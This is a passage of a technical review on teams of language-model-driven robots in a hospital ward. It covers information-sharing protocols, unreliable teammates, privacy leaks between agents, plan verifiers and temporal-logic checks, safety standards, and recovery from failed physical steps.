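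HUDDLE's advantage didn't come from using more computation. In the kitchen and living room, it took fewer rounds than free discussion. It took more rounds in the bedroom, but even with 20 rounds of free discussion there, Sonnet 4.6 was still at 58% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 50%.

The newest models barely needed the HUDDLE protocol in the household environments. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon nearly solved all three environments through free discussion, but they cost more. GPT-5.6 luna using HUDDLE was right 93% of the time at $0.026 per living-room decision, compared with $0.856 per decision for GPT-6 Astra.

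A model can also be too weak to benefit. Qwen3-8B, a candidate for running on a robot because of its small size, went from 57% to 85% in the living room with HUDDLE but stayed below 50% in the kitchen. After training on 1,102 successful discussions by stronger models, it reached 82% in both rooms with free discussion. With HUDDLE, it reached 93% in the living room and 92% in the kitchen.

### What stayed broken in the hospital

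The hospital cases are closest to real ward work. Before a patient enters the scanner room, the team must check the implants, the oxygen cylinder, the infusion pump and any skin patch. No robot can do this alone, because one has the badge for the records room and only another can enter the scanner room. The documents also conflict. In one case, a cylinder's tag disagrees with the log of cylinder changes, and the only robot that knows the tag takes precedence can't read it directly.

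Even GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon struggled with the hard version, which leaves some rules unstated and assigns no roles. HUDDLE improved accuracy by 8 points for GPT-6 Astra and 17 for Gemini 4 Argon. With 12 cases, 8 points is one case, so the gain for GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence by itself. The researchers tested each model on whichever version, easy or hard, poor communication seemed to be holding it back. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon already scored 92% on the easy version without HUDDLE, so the gains don't apply to hospital tasks in general.

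For the other five models, which took the easy version, HUDDLE cut the rate of unshared facts from 89% to 34%, but the rate of ignored facts rose from 28% to 55%. Teymoorianfard and colleagues attribute this rise to the extra information reaching the board, including misleading notes and a patient with a similar name. That is plausible, since a team can't ignore a fact it never received. But an ignored warning protects the patient no better than a missing one, and unsafe approvals in the easy version rose slightly, from 23% to 28%. The protocol also can't correct a misread image. Invented facts or misread images drove 19% of bedroom decisions in free discussion and still drove 12% with HUDDLE.

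When one organisation owns all the robots, it can avoid much of the discussion by sending every image and fact to one model. But in the bedroom, a single Sonnet 4.6 controller with all the robots' information was right 67% of the time, compared with 85% for the HUDDLE team, because it could still move a camera before working out what to look for. The ward's scheduling agent could reasonably act as the central controller, provided it first lists what it doesn't know and plans its inspections.

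### Colleagues who give bad answers

HUDDLE's robots reply promptly to their teammates' questions. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *UnCoBench*, a benchmark that includes less reliable teammates. A main agent has to choose among three candidates and calculate a figure, such as a salary package, using facts that other agents hold. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, each in four versions. In one version, every teammate is reliable. In the other three, one teammate either answers about the wrong thing (April's clearance instead of March's), answers too vaguely ("5–30 years" instead of 17) or misses the first request. The main agent can always get the right fact by asking again.

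| Main agent | Reliable | Wrong context | Too vague | No first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

Most of the 13 models coped well when a colleague didn't reply, since a missing reply is easy to notice. A plausible answer to the wrong question did much more harm, because the main agent often didn't check it. GPT-5.6 Sol followed up on such answers 46.6% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 90.8% of the time, although the two were almost equally accurate with reliable colleagues. A ward therefore can't tell from ordinary success rates which model will notice that a reply names the drink of the previous patient in room 12.

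When three colleagues each failed in a different way on the same task, the six models' accuracy fell to between 5.8% and 45.2%. When colleagues gave wrong-context answers, telling the main agent exactly what had gone wrong and what to ask brought four of the six models close to their normal accuracy. The other two stayed far below it, so they also had trouble using the corrected answer. These were text agents, but a robot team could apply the lesson with little effort by requiring every reply to name the patient, the date and the source.

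Sharing can also fail because of the sender. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a set of puzzles for teams whose members have different information and abilities, agents sent messages their teammates could not receive, even after reading a description of those teammates' limits.

### Right answers from wrong information

Suppose the scheduling agent correctly orders black tea without sugar, but the team's shared notes now contain a false entry that Mrs Hale can eat nuts. Nobody notices the entry until someone plans her lunch. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an off-query failure, because the error lies outside the question the team is answering.

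The OffQuery benchmark uses healthcare and disaster-response cases. The researchers split a reliable description of each case among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence and added false facts to the information that all of them shared. Averaged over seven models and three sets of cases, the teams scored 14.3% on identifying the misled agent, 43.1% on keeping the true facts and dropping the false ones in their final shared notes, and 64.7% on answering the question correctly.

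Teams could answer correctly because many questions didn't depend on the false facts. When GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash worked on the healthcare cases, false facts appeared in 14% to 19% of the explanations for right answers and 61% to 72% of those for wrong answers. The researchers then asked for a broader clinical plan in 100 healthcare cases where the answer was right but false information remained. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the reliable facts. The false facts may not account for all 43, since two plans can differ for other reasons, but the result is a strong reason to test a team's notes as well as its answers.

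Wan and colleagues also propose a remedy, ReGround. Agents first compare their private evidence without looking at the shared notes, and decide which source to distrust. They then check each shared fact against the trusted evidence, delete what it doesn't support, and answer from the corrected notes. On one set of healthcare cases, this raised GPT-5's score for its notes from 33.2% to 78.7%, but its accuracy on the questions only from 86.2% to 88.9%, so measuring the answers alone would have missed most of the improvement.

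Showing agents the shared notes before they discussed their own evidence helped little when the notes were right and did harm when the notes were wrong. On the ward, the scheduling agent could therefore check the admissions list and Mrs Hale's care notes before opening the kitchen's delivery log.

These protocols assume that teammates are honest, even when mistaken, and that nobody tampers with their messages.

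### When the decisive fact is in a patient's record

In HUDDLE, each robot is supposed to share every private fact that could matter. In the MRI cases, those facts come from patient folders, surgical notes and implant records, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues list privacy among the problems they haven't solved. Under the usual privacy rule, data minimisation, an agent should share only what the task requires. But the kitchen robots failed because each one judged for itself which facts the task required. A stricter privacy instruction could make that failure more common.

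Left to themselves, agents tend to share too much with each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that passed a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then sent the patient an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary private data. In the paper's tests, messages between agents contained unnecessary private data in 68.8% of cases, and final outputs did in 27.2%. The tests used models from 2024 and counted needless sharing even within one organisation. Still, a hospital that checks only what its agents tell people would miss most of these disclosures.

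Telling an agent what to withhold reduces leaks but does not prevent them. In *MAGPIE*, where private facts are directly relevant to the task, GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of them when nothing marked them as private and 25.0% when its instructions listed what to withhold. An agent can also read a record without mentioning it. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) planted traceable identifiers in synthetic patient records to detect such access. They recommend both limiting access and auditing the access logs.

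For Mrs Hale's tea, the team can avoid most of the conflict by sending the harmless fact to the agent that holds the sensitive one. The delivery robot reports that the green cartons contain sweetened tea, which anyone may know. The scheduling agent checks this against her care notes and replies, "don't serve that carton". Her notes stay private, though the robots could guess that she avoids sugar. Chu and Shen's results give some support for letting the agent with the sensitive record ask first. When one agent had to look something up for another and messages had to be short, asking for the specific entry gave the right answer in all 100 cases, while sending as much of the table as would fit gave it in 74.

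This works only if the scheduling agent knows what to ask, and too narrow a question can be dangerous. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) gives the example of a cardiologist who wants to assess a drug interaction. An agent that took the request literally would leave out the patient's heart-rhythm diagnosis, which a competent doctor would need. When several sensitive facts have to be considered together, as in the MRI cases, one authorised agent can read them all and pass on only instructions, as with the contractor's robot.

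Robots also collect private information by being in the room and can reveal it by speaking. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that an image that is harmless in a warehouse may be highly sensitive in a hospital room. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a caregiver objects to robots discussing health or family in a hallway. If the delivery robot needs to check Mrs Hale's sugar restriction while in the corridor, it should text the nurse.

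## Checking a plan before anything moves

A team can share every fact it has and still write a bad plan. A verifier, which may be a model or a rule-based program, accepts or rejects the plan before any robot carries it out. Catching a mistake at this stage takes seconds of computing, but nobody can undo the mistake after Mrs Hale has drunk sweetened tea.

### A second model as the checker

The easiest verifier to build is another language model instructed to look for faults, like InteractGen's validator. It needs no formal rules, so it can catch problems nobody thought to write down, such as a full cup on a tilted tray. Even having a model criticise and revise its own work can help. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that one such method improved plans by about 20%, but also warns that a model can justify its own unsafe plan when checking it.

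As with voting, a verifier that uses the same model and evidence as the planner will probably make the same mistakes, so it should read a separate source, such as the admissions list instead of the delivery log. Even then, a model's approval doesn't guarantee that the plan is right, and the same model may reject a plan in one run and accept it in the next.

### Six plans for one battery

*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model verifier adds when it has several plans to choose from. The system plans for two robot arms that take apart electric-car batteries. A vision system lists the parts and their positions as text, and an operator types a request, such as removing the left battery cell. The planner has to list the parts in a workable order, including any screws and cables that the operator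 didn't mention.

The full system works in three stages:

1. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, writes six plans from the same prompt with different random seeds.
2. The same model, now with a verifier's instructions, picks the first plan that meets all its criteria. If none does, it returns an empty list.
3. A fixed program deletes any part whose name and coordinates don't appear word for word in the description of the scene.

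The researchers tested five versions on 600 requests about 200 real scenes, running each request three times. They compared the plans with acceptable sequences without having the robots carry out the plans.

| Set-up | Whole sequence right | First part right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 76.1% | 86.6% | 5.6 s |
| Three plans and verifier | 78.7% | 86.3% | 21.9 s |
| Three plans, verifier and filter | 79.6% | 87.1% | 22.2 s |
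| Six plans and verifier | 81.6% | 88.8% | 32.5 s |
| Six plans, verifier and filter | 82.4% | 89.4% | 32.7 s |

The full system therefore removed about a quarter of the single planner's errors. If the six plans had failed independently, at least one would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time, and a perfect verifier would have found it. Either the plans tended to be wrong together or the verifier often missed a correct one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same model wrote and checked the plans.

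Erdogan and colleagues' full system got 17.6% of sequences wrong. In 10.6% of all runs the first part was wrong, and in the other 7% the plan began correctly and went wrong later. They don't classify these errors, but few can have been invented parts, because the filter deletes those. The filter can't add a missing screw or correct the order. Some of the failures may have been empty lists, which would have delayed the work without damaging anything.

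The checks also covered only text. As Erdogan and colleagues point out, they can't determine whether an arm can reach or grip a part. A plan could count as correct in this test and still be impossible to carry out.

In a pilot with the real arms, seven people without robot experience made 14 requests, and the system planned all 14 as they intended. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that was right 82.4% of the time would still get all 14 right about 7% of the time.

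### Writing a rule that software can test

Some requirements are too important to leave to a model's judgement. Suppose the delivery robot also carries medicine, and the ward has a rule: no delivery until the dose record is checked. Temporal logic can express this rule exactly. In linear temporal logic, the most common kind in robot planning, a plan is a sequence of steps, and each basic fact is true or false at each step. The ward needs two facts, "deliver" (the robot hands over the medicine) and "checked" (an agent checks the dose record). A few symbols connect them:

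| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬p | p is false |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| p W q | p stays true until q becomes true, or for ever if q never does |

The rule is then

¬deliver W checked

A program converts this formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. The automaton starts in "waiting". A check moves it to "cleared", but a delivery before any check moves it to "violated", which it can't leave. To test a plan, the program goes through its steps in order and follows the matching arrows.

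| Step | Plan A | State | Plan B | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect the medicine | Waiting | Collect the medicine | Waiting |
| 2 | Check the dose record | Cleared | Drive to room 12 | Waiting |
| 3 | Drive to room 12 | Cleared | Deliver the medicine | Violated |
| 4 | Deliver the medicine | Cleared | Check the dose record | Violated |

The program accepts plan A and rejects plan B, and it always returns the same result for the same plan. It can also report that the violation occurred at step 3, which gives the planner something specific to fix.

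Checking one finished list of steps is quick, but checking everything that could happen is much harder, because ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways and thirty in about a billion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that checking every possibility becomes impractical as plans get longer and involve more facts. One alternative is to check each action just before the agent takes it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system called Safety Chip that does this, removing any action that would break a temporal-logic rule.

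### Temporal logic for forty robots

In May 2026, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, combined such rules with language models to direct a swarm, a large group of robots on one mission. Their rules have two parts, the planned tasks and a response to each kind of event. For a chemical plant, a rule might be

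planned tasks ∧ G(fire seen → F fire out) ∧ G(casualty seen → F casualty rescued)

where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". Whenever a robot detects a fire, the plan must eventually include putting it out. F sets no deadline, so the formula alone would allow a very late response.

Software converts the rule into an automaton and searches for an order of tasks that satisfies it. A language model then breaks each task into subtasks, and an optimisation program assigns them to robots. The order of the tasks therefore has the strongest guarantee. The subtasks depend partly on the model, and the system's only planning failure in the comparison with other methods occurred in the subtasks.

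People can correct the labels that the vision system gives to objects, confirm the text that goes into task reasoning, revise the model's plans and drag tasks from one robot to another. They can also watch progress through the automaton on a screen. But the main text describes no step at which a person checks the formula before the software uses it, so an operator might confirm the right sentence without finding out that the formula means something else.

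In a simulated chemical plant with 40 robots and one operator, the system handled 41 tasks and 155 subtasks in 11 minutes without breaking an ordering rule. In a harder comparison, it succeeded on 96% of tasks, compared with 76% for the best rival. It completed an average of 72.6 tasks, and the next best completed 31.3.

Temporal logic is only part of the reason for this. In a separate test, completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4 without human verification, and to 47.3 without a library of background knowledge. Chen and colleagues report that the system cut operators' interventions by 77%, but the operator in the 11-minute simulation still used the interface 140 times, or about once every five seconds, which a nurse could not do during a shift.

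Eighteen volunteers also tried the system in simulation. Planning time for non-experts fell from 101 to 48 seconds, and workload scores on a questionnaire fell by 49%. The paper's abstract calls this a 49% drop in physiological stress, but the heart-rate and skin measurements suggest a drop of about 11%.

The hardware trial used eight robots and three operators in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed all eight tasks, with an average of 50 operator interactions per trial. They located themselves with the help of a motion-capture system, which most hospitals couldn't offer.

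### Models propose, a fixed program commits

A stricter design does not let the language model start any action. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives a simple example in which GPT-4 writes plans for stacking blocks, and a rule-based validator approves only plans that obey the rules and reach the goal. The robot carries out only approved plans, however often GPT-4 is wrong.

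Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, extended this in June 2026 to teams whose plans change during the work. Any module, including a language model, may propose an assignment or a repair. A fixed program then checks six conditions. If the proposal were to send the delivery robot up in the ward's lift at 3:05, they would be:

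- The steps that must come first are complete.
- The robot is able to do the job.
- Its battery will last, with some charge in reserve.
- The timing fits the robot's other commitments.
- No other robot has reserved the lift.
- The change leaves finished and protected work alone.

If all six conditions hold, the program updates the task list and the shared record of robots and resources in a single operation, so no agent can read a half-finished update. If any condition fails, the program leaves both unchanged.

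In a simulated factory with 12 robots and 72 tasks, the system finished every task in all five runs and made no invalid commitments, such as giving two robots the same workstation. On a harder simulated construction site, also with 12 robots, it scored 92.1% over 30 runs on a measure of completion that penalises violations. Without the checker, it scored 90.2%, and invalid commitments rose from zero to an average of 26.7 per run. So the checker prevented many violations without reducing the amount of acceptable work.

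The checker refuses the same kinds of violation that the test counts, so the zeros only confirm that the program works as designed. They don't establish that the six conditions are enough to keep people safe. Tang and colleagues also don't name a language model as the source of the proposals in their tests, so it is unclear how well the design handles a model's more unusual mistakes. Their guarantee assumes that the shared record is up to date and not too optimistic. If the record shows the lift as free when a bed is in it, the checker will approve the trip.

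### Limits that don't depend on the model

A plan can pass every check and still bring a robot too close to someone, so the robot also needs safety functions that limit its speed, keep it a certain distance from people, cap the force of its arm and stop it when someone presses a button. These functions should work even if the language model fails completely.

The distance a robot must keep from people shows why a language model can't do this job. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It moves 0.2 metres while reacting and 0.25 metres while braking, and takes 0.7 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.1 metres in that time. The robot must therefore start to react when the person is about 1.6 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error. If the robot travels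 at half the speed, 0.9 metres is enough. A model that needs 2.5 seconds to issue a command would let the robot travel 2.5 metres at full speed before it began to brake.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* notes that this kind of filter, which changes an action as the robot carries it out, blocks only violations that its model of the world can predict. For example, a system that keeps the robot a safe distance from people might miss a patient's outstretched arm if its sensor scans only at ankle height.

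ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was updated in 2025. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force that some robots can exert. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that the new edition also includes the requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document.

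None of this applies directly to the ward. The standard's first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public, and the second part excludes use in a person's healthcare. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, is a closer match for the delivery robot. A hospital should ask which standard a supplier has used, because a certificate for a factory robot may be weak evidence that a robot is safe in a corridor full of patients.

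According to IBF Solutions, the European Union's new Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January. Machines that reach the market before then must comply with the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, as EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements cover machines that contain AI.

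An AI system's high-risk status depends partly on whether it has a safety function. Under the 2026 law, it has one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for assistance, automation or convenience don't qualify. EUROGIP's examples of AI that affects safety include a vision system that detects people, so the ward's person detector would probably qualify. An agent that chooses drinks probably wouldn't, although its mistakes could also harm Mrs Hale.

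### When the rule itself is wrong

Every checker enforces the rule it has, which may not be the rule that people meant. The dose rule above has this fault. Once an agent has checked the record on Monday, the automaton stays in "cleared" for ever, so a plan could deliver Tuesday's medicine without another check. The formula matches the nurse's sentence, but she almost certainly meant a check before every delivery:

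(¬deliver W checked) ∧ G(deliver → X(¬deliver W checked))

The second half sets the automaton back to "waiting" after each delivery.

Rules can also leave out a fact that matters. Someone might translate "no sugar for Mrs Hale" as G ¬add_sugar, meaning that the robot never adds sugar. A plan for the kitchen robot to pour her tea from the sweetened carton would pass, because the robot adds nothing to it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the general problem that a plan can pass verification while relying on incomplete rules, outdated observations or movements that the robot can't make. The safety functions wouldn't catch the wrong tea either, because they only limit the robot's speed, force and distance from people.

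Language models now write many of these formulas, and a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a 2025 case study in which GPT-5 usually produced formal models with correct syntax, but it remained unresolved whether those models had the right meaning. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replace free translation with a series of questions with fixed answers. This suits robots with little computing power and restricts the output to valid formulas, but a wrong answer still produces a wrong rule.

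People can check the translation if they can understand it. *T3 Planner* (2025) used annotators trained in formal methods to check each formula, which a ward could hardly arrange for every request. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) offers a more practical method, in which a fixed program turns the automaton back into English. For the faulty dose rule, the nurse might read, "After one check, the robot may deliver at any time." She could spot the mistake without knowing formal logic. The program must be fixed because a language model might translate the formula back into what the nurse originally said, which would hide the error.

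*As You Wish* (2026) removes people from this step. In its planner for farm missions, one model writes the temporal-logic rules and a separate model checks them. This saves time, but both models could misread the farmer in the same way. A ward could reserve human checks for standing rules, such as the one about doses, because a nurse has to approve each one only once.

### What checking costs

Checks take time. In the battery study, the five extra plans and the verifier added about 27 seconds per request and 5.5 percentage points of accuracy, which works out to roughly eight minutes of waiting for each additional correct plan. The filter added a quarter of a second and 0.8 points, or about 30 seconds per additional correct plan. Simple fixed checks should therefore come first. Erdogan and colleagues suggest stopping early when the plans agree, which would save time on easy requests but let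 through mistakes that all the plans share.

Fixed programs can also be slow when they have many proposals to check. In Tang and colleagues' largest test, a single run with 24 robots, verification took 384 of the 387 seconds of computing. The run had 391 rounds of decisions, so verification averaged only about a second per round.

Refusing good plans is another cost, and the studies say little about it. Tang and colleagues don't count the valid proposals that their checker refused, and Erdogan and colleagues don't report how often their verifier returned an empty list. The cost also depends on how good the planner is. Suppose a checker stops 90% of bad plans and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones:

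| Out of 1,000 plans | Bad plans stopped | Bad plans approved | Good plans refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner wrong 20% of the time | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| Planner wrong 2% of the time | 18 | 2 | 49 |

Most of the checker's refusals are justified with the weaker planner, but nearly three in four are mistakes with the better one, and nurses may start to override the checker out of habit. Even then, the checker is worth having if letting a bad plan through does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as refusing a good one. That is surely true of medicine, but it may not be true of minor choices, such as which biscuit to serve.

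Delay can also make a check out of date. A plan that passed at three o'clock may rely on a corridor that someone blocked two minutes later. For steps that could hurt someone, the team should check the relevant facts again just before the robot acts.

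## When a physical step fails

A plan for Mrs Hale's tea can pass every check and still fail when the robots carry it out. The kitchen robot may mistake a used cup for a clean one, or the cup may slip from its gripper. A bed may block the corridor to room 12. The delivery robot may report that the tea is on the bedside table when it is on the windowsill, out of Mrs Hale's reach. The false report is the hardest of these failures to correct, because the team stops working on a job that isn't finished.

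### Perception, planning and execution

The right remedy for a failed step depends on why it failed. In *DynaHMRC*, each robot has its own agent and the robots elect a leader. The June 2026 experiments with it included 24 trials with real robots. A wheeled base, a tabletop arm and a mobile robot with two arms had to find objects around a room and put them in a basket. The researchers sorted the failures into three kinds, shown here with hypothetical examples from the ward.

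| Kind of error | What went wrong with the real robots | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The vision software missed or confused objects, or a model judged a failed action a success | The robot takes a used cup for a clean one |
| Planning | An agent chose the wrong object, repeated an outdated action or responded badly to a failure | The scheduling agent sends the robot back to the blocked corridor |
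| Execution | A robot didn't reach its destination, lost its grip or put an object in the wrong place | The cup slips from the gripper |

After a slip, the robot can grip the cup again. After a perception error it needs a better look, perhaps from another angle, and after a planning error it needs a different plan. These kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart, since a gripper that closes on empty air may have had the wrong coordinates or may have had the right ones and missed.

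*DynaHMRC* gives no counts for the three kinds, and there were few failures. An earlier system, CoELA, succeeded in four of its eight trials. DynaHMRC succeeded in five of eight with GPT-4o, and in all eight with a small Qwen model trained for this kind of work. That is a good result, but a team with a true success rate of 70% would also succeed in all eight about 6% of the time.

*A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July, reports a larger set of failures. Of 48 failures with real robots, 29 happened because the system chose the wrong spot on an object to grip or line up, and no other cause accounted for more than eight. Perception was therefore this system's main weakness, although choosing where to hold a cup also takes some reasoning about what the cup is for.

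### Errors that come from teamwork

Robots in a team can also hinder each other. In DynaHMRC's simulations, a drone kept reminding a robot arm to put a bowl on a tray when the bowl was already there. On the ward, a delivery robot might similarly ask the kitchen for tea it is already carrying.

The researchers describe eight such errors, and several begin with an outdated idea of the work's progress. Some robots kept searching after they had found and reported the object, sent the same message repeatedly, or went back and forth between a few places. One agent wrote in its reasoning that a book was already on the tray, yet still gave finding the book as a reason to search the bookcase.

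Other errors came from misjudging a teammate or sticking too rigidly to a role. A drone might ask an arm fixed to a table to open the refrigerator. A robot whose job was to carry things might wait for another to finish searching when it could have joined the search. Two robots could also reach for the same object, for example when one put an object within the arm's reach, then picked it up again just as the arm was about to take it. Robots also misjudged distances and hesitated over objects they could have grasped.

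The list doesn't show how often each error occurred, and the errors come from simulation. They still suggest a useful test for a ward, in which someone finishes one step by hand without telling the robots and sees how long the robots keep trying to do it.

### Noticing the failure

Recovery starts when the team detects a failure. After each action, DynaHMRC gives the robot's agent a short text report with the result and, if the action failed, the reason. A grasp might fail because the gripper was already full or because the object was too far away, in which case the report includes the distance. When the researchers removed these reports, average success in simulation fell from 86% to 50%, a larger drop than for any other component they removed.

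A report that a step succeeded is only as reliable as the test behind it. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi et al., 2026) describes a system that counted a drive as successful once the software had found a route, so a robot that then got stuck behind a bed would still pass. For grasping, the system also checked a camera image to see whether the robot had picked up the object, which is much closer to what people care about. The ward could add a further check by weighing the tray.

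People nearby often notice failures first, but the team has to be able to use what they say. In one trial, MICoBot, the robot that divides household jobs with one person, put tissue paper into a gift box and moved on. The user pointed out that the toy car had squashed the paper, and offered to fix it if the robot lifted the car. MICoBot couldn't act on comments about how to do a step, so it thanked the user for offering to help and started talking about the lid and the ribbons. If Mrs Hale says she can't reach her tea, the team should treat the delivery as unfinished, whatever the robot has reported.

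### A loop of planning, acting and checking

He and colleagues built checking into every stage of the work:

1. A planning agent splits the request into subtasks, notes which ones must wait for others and gives each to a suitable robot.
2. Each robot's manipulation agent breaks its subtask into skills and uses the camera to find the exact spots to grip.
3. After each action, a verification agent compares images from before and after and decides whether the action worked.
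4. If it failed but the robot can still do it, the robot corrects the problem itself. If the robot can't, for example because the object is out of reach, the planning agent makes a new plan and may send another robot.

Correcting a slip locally means that the other robots can carry on with their work.

The system succeeded in 72 of 120 trials across six tasks, three for a single two-armed robot and three for teams of robots. In one team task, a robot poured water into a cup of instant noodles while another put food on a plate at a different table, and a third then carried the plate over. On the single-robot tasks, the system succeeded in 39 of 60 trials. A vision-language-action model called π0, trained on 50 demonstrations of each task, succeeded 26 times. π0 often missed an object and then went through the remaining movements.

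The researchers also interfered with four of the tasks by moving an object as the robot reached for it, undoing finished work or putting something out of reach. The table shows the share of cases in which the system got past each stage of recovery, and how often it finished the task.

| Task | Noticed the failure | Made a valid new plan | Carried out the recovery | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
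| Stacking blocks | 90% | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Tidying a table | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Putting an object in a drawer | 90% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Filling and shelving a basket (team) | 90% | 100% | 89% | 40% |

Noticing problems and replanning were easier for the robots than finishing the task. In the team task, they overcame the interference about 80% of the time (0.90 × 1.00 × 0.89) but finished only 40% of the time, so about half of the runs that recovered must have failed for some other reason. The robots also lacked the skill to repair some damage, such as a collapsed stack of blocks.

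The evidence for the verification agent is mixed. The system succeeded in 60% of trials with it and 48% (29 of 60) without it, a gap that could be due to chance. The whole difference came from tidying the table, pouring water and preparing food, where success was 53% with verification and 30% without. On the other three tasks, it was 67% either way. He and colleagues suggest that checking matters most in long jobs, where small errors build up. That fits with success rates multiplying across steps, but they ran only ten trials per task without the verifier.

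### Updating the record

Once the team detects a failure, it has to correct its record before anyone acts again. If the kitchen robot drops the cup, the record should change from "cup on tray" to "cup on floor, tea spilled, no clean cup found yet". Otherwise the delivery robot may set off with an empty tray.

He and colleagues tested what happens when the agents can't look back at their earlier actions. Success in preparing food fell from ten trials in 20 to one in ten. Without that history, an instruction to "place" something, for example, could mean that the robot already held the object or still had to pick it up.

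A longer memory isn't always better, though. In one of *DynaHMRC*'s simulated tasks, agents using GPT-4o remembered either their last 10 or last 15 steps. With the longer memory, success rose from 65% to 89% when the goal stayed the same, but fell from 71% to 56% when the goal changed partway through. *DynaHMRC* attributes the drop to old goals that stayed in the prompt and distracted the agents. When the nurse changes an order, the scheduling agent should therefore mark the old one as cancelled, not just add the new one below it.

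With a central record, one mistake can also stop the whole team. In a simulated run of COHERENT, a system with a central planner, the planner misjudged how much of the work was done, and all the robots stood idle while an object was still missing. Recording who observed each fact, and when, would make such a mistake easier to find.

### Trying again or sending another robot

A second attempt helps if the first failed by chance. If a gripper slips at random 20% of the time, at least one of two attempts will succeed 96% of the time. But if the robot chose the wrong spot on the cup and chooses it again, the second attempt will fail too. Choosing the wrong spot caused most of the failures that He and colleagues recorded, so a retry should usually change something. A mobile robot in DynaHMRC first tries a different standing position, then uses the reported distance to move closer.

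Some steps are also dangerous to repeat. Driving to room 12 twice only wastes time, but handing over medicine twice could harm Mrs Hale. If the result of the check after a delivery is unclear, the robot should ask someone whether she has the medicine before it does anything else.

When a robot can't do the step at all, the team needs another route or another robot. In DynaHMRC's simulations, some areas closed during the task, and a robot discovered this only when it failed to enter one. The trained Qwen model still succeeded 98% of the time. A conventional search program succeeded 12% of the time, partly because it kept returning to the closed areas. In other runs, a robot dropped out of the team without warning. The trained model then finished 79% of tasks, and GPT-4o finished 60%.

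Finding a substitute depends on knowing what each robot can do. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory demonstrated this with an agent that had to measure a bag's temperature. The agent picked the robot with a thermal camera, worked out its distance from the bag, moved it into position and took the reading. The laboratory has also run more complex tests outdoors with drones and ground robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Agentic AI for Robot Teams* (2026), an announcement of a talk about this research, mentions challenges and practical lessons but doesn't name them. The demonstrations are evidence that an agent can match robots to jobs, but not of how often it fails or how well it recovers.

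### Asking a person to take over

Sometimes no robot in the team can fix a failure. Hasegawa and colleagues gave their robots a "help" skill for these cases. When an action fails, the language model can try again or write a request to an operator, for example to pick up an object that the robot can't find. After making a request, the model stops planning while the operator controls the robot remotely.

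Twelve people, nearly all of them students, tried the system in a mock home. A robot with an arm had to pick up six pieces of rubbish and put them in a box on a second robot, which carried them to a collection point. The participants had 25 minutes under each of three conditions.

| Who controlled the robots | Average pieces collected | Easy pieces | Hard pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
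| The model, with a person's help on request | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| The model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On its own, the robot kept looking for objects it couldn't detect or had dropped without noticing. It grasped some of the easy pieces, but a piece counted only once it reached the collection point, so its score of zero slightly understates how well it did.

Help on request was clearly better than no help. It did worse than full remote control, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 12 participants, that doesn't mean the two were equally good. Everyone also used full remote control first, so they had more practice by the time they tried help on request. Scores on a workload questionnaire did not differ clearly between the two, although some participants said helping only on request was less tiring.

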